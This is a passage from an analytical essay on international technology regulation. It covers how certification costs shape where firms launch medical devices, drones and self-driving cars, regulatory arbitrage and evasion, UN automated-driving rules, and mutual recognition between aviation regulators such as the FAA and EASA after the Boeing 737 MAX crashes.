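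Substituting near misses for crashes brings back the problem of matching outcome measures. If one authority counts every approach under 1.5 seconds as a near miss and another uses 2.5, the second will record more near misses from identical driving. Two regulators can keep different rules for cars and still compare how safe the cars are, but they would first have to agree on what to count and require companies to report the distance driven.

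## Where firms launch first, delay and regulatory arbitrage

Safety data take years to collect, and firms choose their markets long before then. People in a country can use a new drone, driverless car or diagnostic program only if a firm first decides that it is worth certifying there.

### A simple model of entry

A firm will certify a product in a market when the profit it expects there exceeds the certification cost that its existing evidence does not cover. Let π be the expected profit before certification, C the cost of certifying from nothing, and s the share of that cost that existing evidence saves. The firm enters when

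π > (1 − s) × C.

The cost of certification, C, includes tests, fees and staff time. In *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024), from the device makers' association MedTech Europe, the average costs of a first certificate under the EU's device regulation add up to about €4.2 million, and 93 per cent of that pays for the maker's own staff. Assessment of the technical file took 21.8 months on average.

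Suppose certification costs €4 million in each of three markets. Before that cost, a firm expects a profit of €40 million in the large market, €3 million in the medium one and €1 million in the small one. It certifies in the large market first and pays the full cost, because it has no evidence yet. Whether it enters the other two depends on how much of the evidence from the first certification their regulators accept.

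| Share of evidence reused | Cost left in each later market | Medium market (€3m) | Small market (€1m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €4m | Stays out | Stays out |
| 50% | €2m | Enters | Stays out |
| 90% | €0.4m | Enters | Enters |

In the first row, the firm never applied, so no regulator has refused the product and neither authority has a record of what its public is missing.

The same calculation explains delay. Suppose the product sells for six years, and the other regulators accept the evidence only after the large market has approved the product, which takes a year. Waiting then costs the firm a sixth of its profit in the other markets. If regulators accept half the evidence, a firm in the €3 million market loses €1 million by applying at once (3 − 4) and earns €0.5 million by waiting (2.5 − 2). In a €15 million market, it earns €11 million by applying at once and €10.5 million by waiting,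 so it applies at once. On these figures, markets worth less than €2.4 million never get the product, those worth between €2.4 million and €12 million get it late, and those worth more get it without delay.

If the share rises to 90 per cent, the firm enters any market worth more than about €0.5 million. But waiting then saves it €3.6 million instead of €2 million, so the €15 million market gets the product a year later than before. A regulator can avoid this delay by accepting the same test data on the day the firm files them elsewhere, rather than relying on another authority's finished decision.

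### Medical devices after the EU's 2017 regulation

The EU's device regulation, which has applied since 2021, raised C in Europe. If the model is right, firms should launch there first less often and drop the products that sell least.

Medical devices used to reach Europe before the United States. Of the 206 heart, bone and nerve devices in the 2016 BMJ study that were approved in both places, 129 reached Europe first. *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger, 2021) found the same pattern for AI devices approved from 2015 to March 2020, with Europe first for 80 of the 124 approved in both places. FDA's *2024 CDRH Innovation Report* acknowledges that many developers once avoided launching in the United States first, partly because the agency's processes lagged behind the technology.

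Medical device makers now report a shift towards seeking American approval first. In a MedTech Europe survey of 138 makers, the share of large firms that prefer the EU for a first approval fell from 72 per cent before the EU's device regulation to 39 per cent after it, while the share that prefer the United States rose from 14 to 44 per cent. Among small and medium-sized firms, the EU's share fell from 77 to 58 per cent. A University of California centre, with help from the Boston Consulting Group, surveyed more than 100 executives. *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU*, by Johnson, McCaney and colleagues, reported from that survey that 89 per cent of companies would put American approval first. Four German industry associations, BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH, surveyed 245 makers for *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746)* (2025).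 Forty per cent had stopped launching innovations in the EU because of the regulations, and more than half of those launched elsewhere instead, mostly in the United States.

The trade associations wanted lighter rules, and the German ones ran their survey to support a proposal for revising those rules. MedTech Europe's respondents also had to recall what they preferred years earlier. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of its device rules nevertheless accepts that first launches are moving abroad, particularly to the United States. It could not credibly estimate how far the regulation alone has reduced the supply of devices, because nobody has a complete count of what was on sale before.

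The United States also became more attractive in these years. *FDA's strategic priorities include bringing half of new technologies to US market* (McCarty, 2022) reported that the agency wanted half of the makers of novel technologies to launch there first or in parallel with other major markets by the end of 2025. By the time of the California survey, the FDA said almost two thirds planned to do so, according to MedTech Dive. *Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices* (Gupte, Nitave and Gobburu, 2025) found that devices in the FDA's priority programme for breakthrough devices waited 230 days on average for premarket approval, against 399 for others, and that the EU had no equivalent programme. In the California survey, 55 of 73 chief executives and regulatory heads named payment by insurers and health systems as a barrier to innovation, more than named any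 other. In the model, this barrier lowers π regardless of what certification costs.

The evidence on dropped products fits the model better. Makers told the European Commission that they discontinued devices because of low sales volumes, low profitability or revenue that did not justify approval. Devices for rare conditions are the extreme case, since few patients need them even in a large market. In a MedTech Europe survey, 29 per cent of the makers of such devices planned to move none of them to the new rules. RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* describes a survey by the consultancy EY in which 69 per cent of large companies had cut their range, compared with only 13 per cent of smaller ones. The model can explain this gap even if certification costs weigh most on small firms, because it applies product by product. A large company has more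 slow sellers to drop, while a small one may have nothing else to sell.

Makers do not always sell a product in every member state, even when its certificate is valid across the EU. In the German survey, 38 per cent of makers kept some products out of certain countries because of national requirements such as language rules and separate databases. They named Slovakia, Hungary, Croatia and Romania as the countries most affected. Meeting the requirements there adds little cost, but the expected profit is also small.

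### AI devices approved on one side only

Muehlematter and colleagues counted 98 AI devices approved only in the United States, 116 only in Europe and 124 in both, so 63 per cent were approved in only one place. Large companies made 31 per cent of the devices approved in both places, but only 8 or 9 per cent of the rest. Large companies usually have sales staff in more countries, which raises π, and people who already know the foreign rules, which lowers C.

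More recent counts cover single specialties. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) found 36 AI devices for intensive care, with 21 available only in the United States, nine only in the EU and six in both. The pattern is reversed for software that reads eye images. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that 25 of 36 such products were approved only in the EU and one only in the United States. The FDA's demand for clinical evidence may explain part of this difference, since few makers have run a trial like the one that supported IDx-DR.

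Approval in only one market does not prove that divergent rules kept a product out of others. Many small firms would sell only at home even if every country had the same rules, and Europe has no complete register for checking whether a product was approved there.

Australia comes closest to the small market in the model. All eight eye products approved in Australia also had European approval, and Australia's regulator accepts European certificates as evidence. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* found 125 AI device listings in Australia and 1,357 in the United States. The gap in distinct products may differ because the American listings include repeat versions. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, reduced the FDA's 1,614 entries to 1,195 distinct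 devices.

### What counts as regulatory arbitrage

In regulatory arbitrage, a firm chooses a place because its rules are easier. One way to check for this is to ask whether the firm would have gone to the same place if every country had the same rules. If so, it went there because of customers, costs or local need.

Regulatory arbitrage is lawful, whereas a firm that breaks an applicable rule or conceals what it is doing from the authority commits evasion. A regulatory sandbox differs from both because an authority invites firms to try a product under relaxed or temporary rules, within limits it has set. A firm may join for reasons of arbitrage, but the authority has decided in advance how much risk to accept and what it wants to learn.

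Amazon's drone tests in Britain were regulatory arbitrage through a sandbox. In 2014 the company asked the FAA for permission to test outdoors, but by the time the agency approved a model, in March 2015, Amazon had already replaced it. In July 2016 the British authorities agreed to trials beyond the pilot's sight, with one person supervising several drones. Part 107, the FAA's new drone rule, would have allowed such trials only by waiver. Amazon made its first delivery to a customer near Cambridge that December, but its regular service began in the United States, in California and Texas, in late 2022.

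Zipline chose Rwanda more because of need than regulation. In October 2016 it began flying blood to hospitals there under a government contract. Roads were slow, and blood is hard to stock because it expires. Nisingizwe and colleagues (Lancet Global Health, 2022) found that drone deliveries took about 50 minutes on average, at least 79 minutes less than road transport, and that 67 per cent less blood expired in hospitals. People living under the flight paths might also need the blood. Zipline would probably have gone to Rwanda under uniform rules, though not as soon, because few aviation authorities at the time would have allowed routine flights beyond the operator's sight.

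Wing began with regulatory arbitrage, but its later launches were closer to an ordinary choice of market. Its parent company tested drones in Queensland in 2014, when Australia's rules were more permissive than America's. Australia approved a commercial service in Canberra's suburbs in April 2019. The FAA certified Wing as an air carrier the same month, and deliveries in Virginia began that October. Canberra residents complained mostly about noise, which an aviation safety approval does not resolve.

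### Uber in California and Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the state's testing permit, which cost $150. Uber argued that the law did not cover cars that a person had to monitor. California's DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week later. Uber then sent the cars to Arizona, which required no special permit and whose governor had publicly invited the company. The move was regulatory arbitrage, while driving in California without the permit was evasion unless one accepts Uber's reading of the law.

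In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The board blamed the driver first, then Uber's poor safety procedures, and also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor.

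California's rules probably would not have saved Elaine Herzberg. They required firms to train test drivers and to report crashes and driver takeovers, but no official tested the software. Uber had obtained a California permit by March 2017, so the permit rule it had resisted was not hard to meet. The stronger criticism of Arizona is that it had no routine way to learn that Uber had cut the crew from two people to one.

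### Choosing a certifier in Europe

Firms can also practise regulatory arbitrage without moving. In Europe, medical device makers can choose among notified bodies (private certifiers) and carmakers among national authorities, because one approval is valid across the EU.

If certifiers each had an independent 80 per cent chance of rejecting a flawed device, a maker that tried them one after another would have a 59 per cent chance of approval within four attempts (1 − 0.8⁴). In 2012 undercover reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph offered certifiers an invented hip implant with known flaws, and some were willing to approve it.

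The breast-implant scandal that broke in those years is a less clear case of shopping for a lenient certifier. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, used industrial silicone in place of the medical grade that its German certifier had approved. It concealed the substitution, which was evasion, and there is little evidence that it chose the certifier for its leniency. The weakness was in the checking of manufacturers. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections under the old directive. The FDA had inspected the factory in 2000 and sent a warning letter.

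Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised laboratory tests and cut emissions only during them. This was also evasion, since EU law already banned such devices. A firm's choice of approval authority affected enforcement, because only the approving country could withdraw an approval. When Germany accused Fiat Chrysler of a similar offence in 2016, Italy, which had approved the cars, rejected the charge. Volkswagen's cheating came to light in the United States, where researchers had tested its cars on the road.

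Both scandals led to tighter rules. Device certifiers must now make unannounced visits to makers, and a maker must disclose any earlier refusal when it applies to another certifier. Since 2020 the Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls and fine makers up to €30,000 per car. But according to the Commission's evaluation, national authorities still supervise device certifiers without direct central oversight and interpret the requirements differently.

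### The race to the bottom

Critics of divergence fear that arbitrage will drag every regime down to the weakest one. Their argument needs four premises.

1. A firm can certify in one place and still sell wherever it wants.
2. Certification costs are large enough to change where it goes.
3. Governments or certifiers gain from attracting firms and are able to ease their requirements.
4. The harm falls on other people, or comes to light too late to change the decision.

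If all four conditions hold, each regime eases its rules to keep its firms, the others follow, and none can stop without losing firms. European device certifiers met all four before the 2017 regulation. They earned fees from the makers they judged, their certificates were valid in about 30 countries, and patients in any of those countries could be harmed. Arizona met fewer, because testing there gave Uber no right to operate in California and the woman who died in the crash was a local resident. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash.

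Regulators compete for first launches. The FDA wants American patients to get important devices "first in the world", though it denies that this means competing with other countries. In December 2025 the European Commission responded to complaints about its rules by proposing to simplify them. Simplifying a procedure does not always weaken it. MedTech Europe found that more than half of certification time falls before the review starts or after it ends. Shortening those stages would bring launches back to Europe at little risk to patients, whereas accepting less clinical evidence could harm them.

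### The California and Brussels effects

Competition can also raise standards. Federal law has let California set its own emission limits for cars since 1967 and has let other states adopt them since 1977. Many did, and carmakers often found it cheaper to build one cleaner model for the whole country than to run two production lines. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar Brussels effect, in which firms follow EU rules worldwide although no other government requires it. She argued that it depends on a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who can't easily move elsewhere, and a product or process that is hard to split by region.

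The last condition depends on whether it costs more to give every customer the strict version or to keep a second, laxer one. If the strict version costs €50 more per unit and keeping a second version costs €20 million, a firm that sells 300,000 units outside the strict market would pay €15 million to give everyone the strict version, so it makes only one. A firm that sells a million units outside it would pay €50 million, so it makes two. Apple changed the iPhone's charging port worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline, because keeping the old port elsewhere would have meant making a second phone. When EU law made it allow rival app stores in 2024, it did so only in the EU. Software firms can more easily limit strict versions to strict markets because turning off a feature by location costs little.

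Firms' decisions about which markets to enter also limit how far a strict regime can raise standards elsewhere, because a country that firms leave has no influence on what they build for other markets. In the earlier example, the large market could add €30 million to the cost of certification and the firm would still enter, but the medium market would lose the firm if it added €1 million.

Medical devices show how this influence can fade. The Commission counts 125 other jurisdictions that rely on European device certificates, so a certificate is worth far more than sales in the EU alone. But it also reports that problems with the new regulation have made those jurisdictions less likely to rely only on Europe. Makers can often sell the same device everywhere else without preparing the European file.

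The race to the bottom is therefore most likely where one easy approval gives access to many markets, the approving body benefits from granting it, and faults take years to appear. Strict rules are most likely to raise standards in other places when authorities control entry to a large market themselves and a second version costs more than building everything to the strict rule. Neither is likely where each place must approve the service separately and the harm stays local, as with robotaxis and delivery drones. Firms then launch first in places that allow them, and the rules elsewhere can stay as they are. Shared software complicates this. California's freeway ban led Waymo to stop freeway rides in other states too, because its cars there had the same software fault. Once the company has a fix, it could resume freeway rides in Texas while California is still reviewing the evidence.

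## Harmonisation, or writing one rule for everyone

Firms would have less reason to choose between regimes if every regime applied the same technical requirements. Governments have pursued this for cars since the 1950s through a United Nations body now called the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, or WP.29. It administers three treaties. One covers periodic inspections of vehicles in use. The other two, from 1958 and 1998, set technical rules for new vehicles. These two have very different consequences for a manufacturer that wants to sell abroad.

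### The 1958 and 1998 Agreements

The 1958 Agreement suits countries that use type approval. It has been in force since June 1959 and had 60 parties in early 2026, according to the United Nations. Its parties adopt UN Regulations, such as the one on helmets, and each chooses which to apply. A party that applies a regulation must accept the approvals that other applying parties grant under it, so a headlamp approved in Germany can be sold in Japan without new tests. UN Regulations have replaced more than 50 EU directives, according to the European Commission (2025). By November 2026, 23 authorities had entered 153,000 approvals in a shared database, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

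The United States never joined the 1958 Agreement. Its manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so it has no approvals to offer in exchange for accepting other countries' approvals. Governments wrote the 1998 Agreement to include such countries, and its parties now include the United States, Canada, China, the EU and Japan. They agree on global technical regulations, which are common texts that do not bind manufacturers by themselves. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), after a vote each party should start writing all or part of the text into national law by its usual procedure. A party that concludes it cannot do so must give the reason in writing. The agreement sets no firm deadline. The United States voted for a global technical regulation on pedestrian protection in 2008, and NHTSA did not propose a matching standard until 2024.

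If Germany, Japan, China and the United States all write the same brake test into law, a carmaker can build one car for all four. With a German approval, it can also sell the car in Japan, but it must apply again in China and self-certify the car in the United States.

A UN Regulation needs a four-fifths majority to pass, whereas a global technical regulation needs consensus, so a single opposing vote can block it.

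### Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation

On 24 June 2026, governments adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving under the 1958 Agreement and a matching text under the 1998 Agreement. More than half of the parties to the 1958 Agreement took part in the first vote, which was unanimous, and 13 parties to the 1998 Agreement, including the United States and China, backed the second text, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Both texts cover cars, vans, buses and lorries that can do the whole driving task, but not driver assistance.

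Regulation 185 will enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 Agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). No authority can grant an approval under it before then. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) instead reported that the rules would take effect in roughly one month. The global technical regulation took effect as soon as the parties voted for it, but only as a text for countries to copy.

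Older UN rules assume a human driver, so the parties to the 1958 Agreement also adopted 92 amendments to them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The United States has not overhauled its rules in this way, so Zoox needed an exemption for a car without a steering wheel.

The rules require an automated system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quoted this wording from the January draft. According to *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, the adopted text keeps this standard and also requires systems to operate without unreasonable risk. The draft also required the system to follow traffic rules and not cause collisions.

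A maker has to do five things to show that its system meets this standard and keeps meeting it.

1. It runs a safety management system, which assigns responsibility for safety and sets procedures for finding hazards, controlling suppliers and handling changes. Auditors check it.
2. It writes a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence.
3. It tests the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and shows that the simulator's results are credible.
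4. It monitors the vehicles in use and reports serious events to the authorities.
5. It equips each vehicle to record safety-relevant data from the driving system.

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes can illustrate how these parts would fit together. A maker might claim that its car does not enter closed lanes. Its argument would be that the car recognises cones, signs and barriers early enough to change lanes or stop. Its evidence might be 10,000 simulated closures, 200 on a track and a log of real ones, and it would check the simulator's predictions against the track results for the same layouts. The authority could then stage some closures of its own. If a car drove into a closed lane after approval, the maker would have to investigate, and might find that one of its claims was false.

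GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, described the rules as relying more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping took the opposite approach, with a formula for when a car must avoid a collision.

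### What each country still decides

The common rules require a car to obey local traffic law but do not harmonise that law, so a system approved in one country may meet unfamiliar signs or priority rules in the next. Germany has proposed that, before approving a lane-keeping system, an authority should inform its counterparts in the other countries where the system will operate and give them evidence that the system can follow their traffic rules (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*). American traffic law varies by state and city, and the Alliance sees no practical way for a federal standard to cover a different software version for each place.

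National and local authorities also still decide whether automated vehicles may operate, so Regulation 185 will not oblige a European city to admit robotaxis. The rules do not settle liability either. The Alliance fears that American lawyers could obtain a maker's safety case in a lawsuit and use its frank discussion of hazards as an admission, a risk it considers specific to the United States. If the Alliance is right, a maker might write a more guarded safety case for American regulators than for European ones.

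Countries can also add requirements. China's delegate told the working party in January 2026 that the Chinese regulation would build on the global text but include additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A car that meets the global text could therefore still fail to meet China's rules.

The United States has yet to decide how to use the global text, and two groups that support it disagree on how NHTSA should apply it. The Alliance argues that reviewing a safety case before sale amounts to type approval, which NHTSA has no legal power to carry out. It suggests a documentation rule with audits instead. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, wants NHTSA to require approval in advance and an independent review of each safety case.

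### How far two authorities can differ on one safety case

Authorities can interpret the phrase "competent and careful human driver" differently. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, and hard braking slows the car at 7 m/s². One authority assumes a driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds. The car travels 11.1 metres before that driver brakes and 13.8 metres during braking, so it just stops in time. Another authority assumes a reaction time of 1.2 seconds, and that driver hits the pedestrian at about 31 kilometres per hour. An automated car that hits the pedestrian at 20 kilometres per hour does worse than the first driver and better than the second. Both reaction times are defensible, so one country could refuse the car and the other approve it on the same test result.

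Authorities could disagree more deeply over the kind of comparison to make. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let makers choose how to apply the standard, provided they explain their choice, and does not favour any approach. A maker could compare its system with a model driver or examine how it behaves in particular situations. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they kept passing stopped school buses, which a careful driver does not do. An assessor who weighed total harm might approve such a system, while one who checked each behaviour might not.

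The amount of testing is also open. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on tests of what a car does when it can't continue driving. The proposal removed references to the number of test users and to statistical methods for choosing that number, and encouraged the maker to justify its choice of scenarios (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Assessors will pick their own scenarios for confirmatory tests.

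Experience in the EU suggests that authorities can apply the same legal text differently. The EU has had a single regulation on driverless cars since 2022, but its authorities needed an interpretation document in 2024 and two addenda in 2025 to apply it consistently, according to JRC (2025), a report from the Commission's research centre. A similar document for the UN rules is due for consideration in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 should enter into force (GlobalAutoRegs). It will explain the rules without adding obligations, so an authority could still reach its own conclusion.

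### Common methods without a treaty

Drone and medical regulators have harmonised more loosely. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, wrote the SORA method for scoring the risk of a drone flight but cannot require its members to use it. EASA adopted the method, and Britain introduced its own version in April 2025. The FAA also belongs to JARUS but based its proposed Part 108 on a different approach. British and Norwegian operators now score ground risk in nearly the same way, but each still needs permission from the other country's authority to fly there.

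The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, founded in 2011, includes the American, European, Japanese and Chinese regulators. In January 2025 it published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, which built on a 2021 text by the American, British and Canadian authorities. Under these principles, for example, makers should keep test data separate from training data and assess how the doctor and the software perform together.

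The second of those principles applies directly to the dispute between Harrison.ai and the FDA over reader studies, but does not settle it because it leaves the kind of test open. The forum had already published a three-step method for evaluating medical software in 2017, and European makers follow the same steps in their clinical evaluations. The FDA issued the method as guidance, but most American clearances still depend on comparison with an older device. Shared principles help a maker prepare its evidence once, though each regulator still decides how much evidence it requires.

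### Objections to common rules

Common rules can take so long to write that the technology is in use before they are finished. Sidley estimates that work on the global technical regulation took roughly ten years, and robotaxis were running in more than two dozen cities before governments voted. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules, replied in The Star's *UN* (2024) that regulators had also settled the rules for electric vehicles before those cars reached the market. The comparison doesn't fit robotaxis, which were already carrying paying passengers when he made it. A stronger reply is that rules can be changed faster than they are first written. Governments more than doubled the speed limit in Regulation 157 within about two years of its taking effect. The new rules already need that kind of revision because they do not yet cover remote assistance, in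 which staff help a car that is stuck. The drafting group has asked for three more years.

A rule that needs many countries' votes may also end up only as strict as the least demanding of them will accept. Richard Damm, who chairs the working party, told AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety", but someone in his position would be expected to say so. The Alliance's complaint that the duty not to cause collisions is unachievable is better evidence that the rule wasn't weakened. Countries can add stricter requirements under the 1998 Agreement, but under the 1958 Agreement a country that applies Regulation 185 must accept other parties' approvals. It therefore depends on how strictly the most lenient party interprets "competent and careful". Its main protection is that it can decline to apply the regulation.

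Detailed rules can lock in the technology of their day, as America's helmet tests have done since 1973. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor who works on automated driving, calls the new rules technology-neutral and not tied to one use (University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026)). This is true of the driving requirements, which do not prescribe sensors or software. The Alliance objects more to the long documentation requirements, which it argues can freeze a design and slow updates. It also objects that the draft's rules on simulation cover even the qualifications of individual staff. An open standard suits every generation of cars, which a numerical test may not, but assessors can disagree about whether a car meets it, whereas a numerical test gives the same result in every laboratory.

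Critics also worry that makers write the rules that govern them. Carmakers and suppliers took part in the drafting, but only governments voted. For the drafting workshops between June 2024 and June 2026, GlobalAutoRegs lists five papers from the makers' international associations, including a plan for mutual recognition, and eight from the British government. A European road-safety group, ETSC, co-wrote proposals for the guidance. Governments also kept the "competent and careful" comparison, although the Alliance, an industry group, wanted measurable criteria instead. But a count of papers cannot measure influence, because the makers hold most of the data on how their systems drive, and the drafters had to rely partly on what the makers chose to show them.

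## Mutual recognition and the trust it requires

Common rules take years to write, and some countries will never adopt them. Mutual recognition lets countries keep their own rules. Regulators vary widely in how much of another country's work they accept, and in how much trust this requires.

### What one regulator can accept from another

The smallest step toward mutual recognition is to accept another country's test results. Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have accepted each other's safety tests on chemicals, provided the laboratory follows agreed methods and a national inspectorate monitors it. A pesticide maker can run a toxicity study once and file it in Germany, Japan and the United States, though each authority still decides whether to allow the pesticide.

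Accepting a certificate goes further, because the foreign authority also decides whether the product complies. EASA can certify that a European aircraft part meets American requirements, and the FAA will rely on that finding. Countries in the 1958 Agreement on vehicles similarly accept each other's approvals, but they all apply one set of rules.

A country can also accept the other side's rules. Since 1998, most goods that are legal to sell in Australia or New Zealand have been legal to sell in both, even where the two countries' requirements differ. Medicines, medical devices and road vehicles were among the exemptions from the start, so even these close neighbours did not accept each other's rules for some products whose failure can kill. South Korea's trade treaty with the United States is a rare case of a country accepting another's rules for cars.

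Under reliance, a country accepts another's certification work without having its own accepted in return. Britain lets hospitals buy medical devices that carry the EU's CE mark, for example, but the EU doesn't accept British certificates.

### Five premises

A second review of a foreign product costs time and money, and it is worth having only if it catches something. The argument for dropping it rests on these premises:

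1. Both sides seek a similar level of safety.
2. Each assessor is competent and independent.
3. The product and its conditions of use are the same on both sides.
4. Each side shares the problems it finds later.
5. Either side can withdraw.

The more a country accepts from another, the more it depends on these five conditions. Countries can accept each other's test results without requiring similar levels of safety, because a toxicity result is equally useful to a country with a strict limit and one with a lax limit. Accepting a foreign certificate that a product meets the importing country's own requirements doesn't require similar levels of safety either. A country that accepts foreign rules needs all five conditions.

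The value of a second review depends on how independent it is. Suppose one aircraft design in 50 has a serious flaw, and the first authority misses one such flaw in ten. One design in 500 would then enter service with a serious flaw. A second authority that runs its own tests and catches 60 per cent of the remaining flaws would cut this to one in 1,250. If it mostly rereads the maker's analysis and catches only 10 per cent, the figure would be about one in 556, and dropping the second review would lose little safety.

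### How the FAA and EASA divide the work

The United States and the EU signed their aviation safety agreement in 2008, and it took effect in 2011. Under the FAA's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community*, each side accepts the other's findings and approvals but not, in general, its rules. An American jet must therefore meet European requirements before European airlines can fly it, but the FAA does much of the checking on EASA's behalf. EASA does the same for the FAA with European aircraft.

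EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* sets out three routes for one authority to accept another's approval. Minor design changes and most repair designs need no application, because the first authority's approval is valid on both sides. For other changes that raise no new questions, the second authority issues its own certificate within 15 working days, without a technical review. New aircraft types normally get a technical review, as do changes that involve new technology, an exemption or a new way of showing compliance.

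Even then, the second authority may examine in depth only the matters that triggered the review. The first authority checks everything else against the second authority's rules and decides which route an application takes. The second authority can question that choice only later, in an audit of sampled files.

Each agency keeps a list of topics it wants to examine itself. In December 2025, EASA (2025) added the use of multicore processors to its list for large American aeroplanes and removed two entries on off-the-shelf electronics. The lists let the agencies extend trust one topic at a time, so neither has to judge the other as a whole.

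EASA and the FAA now review very little when one validates a simple aircraft that the other has certified. *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft* (Daeschler, 2024), a letter from EASA's certification director to the FAA, introduced a lighter process for gliders, balloons and conventional small aeroplanes and helicopters. The second authority reads only the flight manual, the maintenance instructions and the noise and emissions data, and must comment within two months. The agencies' updated annex of February 2026 aims for automatic acceptance but excludes electric propulsion, so air taxis do not benefit. AVweb reports that the agencies agreed at their 2026 conference to work on common approval pathways for newer technologies.

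The agreement also requires the authority in the country of design to investigate defects and tell the other authority about every unsafe condition it knows of. The country where an aircraft is registered makes the final decision on how to respond. Either side can act immediately against a danger, as long as it informs the other within 15 days. If consultations fail to settle a disagreement over findings, either side can stop accepting the disputed findings by giving 30 days' written notice with reasons. Either side can also end the whole agreement with 60 days' notice. Earlier approvals stay valid in both cases.

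### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, MCAS, software Boeing had added to the flight controls, repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The FAA (2021) summary of the redesign listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue, followed by the repeated commands.

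Boeing employees had done part of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. American law allows this, and under the agreement with Europe these employees' findings are as valid as the FAA's own. After the crashes the FAA invited other countries' regulators to examine the process, and the resulting panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it properly and that the Boeing employees doing certification work had faced "undue pressures". PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) adds that Boeing had withheld key information from regulators and pilots.

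EASA accepted the 737 Max in 2017 on the strength of the FAA's work, and the FAA had relied on Boeing. Mutual recognition assumes a competent and independent assessor, and that assumption failed one level below where foreign regulators were looking. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes Boeing as in effect auditing its own design, and calls the regulators' report a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among regulators.

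More foreign review of the kind done in 2017 might have changed nothing, since Boeing had kept the facts from everyone. A review that started from the aircraft's behaviour, such as a simulator session in which the sensor fails, might have had a better chance of finding the problem. Delegation alone doesn't explain the failure, because EASA also lets approved design companies make some findings, and no agency has enough engineers to check every part. A foreign regulator needs to know which findings the maker's own staff made and how closely the first authority checked them.

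EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It used its own power to act against a danger and did not need to suspend the EU–US aviation safety agreement. It then refused to delegate the approval of Boeing's changes to the FAA, reviewed the flight controls well beyond MCAS and sent its own pilots on test flights.

The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021. EASA's conditions differed slightly from the FAA's. It lets pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and at first it barred the aircraft from some high-precision landing approaches. Boeing also agreed to develop another source of the data that the faulty sensors had supplied.

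The agreement stayed in force throughout. Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, says the legal framework is highly harmonised, but the way EASA validates foreign aircraft in practice varies with events such as the MAX grounding. The same agreement can therefore allow light or heavy checking, depending on how much the agencies trust each other at the time.

### Gulfstream, Bombardier and the right to withdraw

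Canada has a separate arrangement with the United States. The country where an aircraft is designed certifies it first, and other countries usually validate that decision but may refuse or ask for more data (Lampert and Shepardson, 2026, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat*). Canada used to approve American aircraft with little examination. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that since the MAX crashes Canada has wanted to go through them with "a fine-tooth comb".

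This change affected the Gulfstream G500, G600, G700 and G800 business jets, which the FAA certified between 2018 and 2025. Gradek says it did so under an exemption that let Gulfstream address the risk of ice in the fuel system later. Transport Canada held back its approval over concerns about operations in extreme cold. If he is right, two premises were in doubt, since the FAA had accepted a temporary gap in the evidence and Canadian winters are harsher than the conditions many American owners face.

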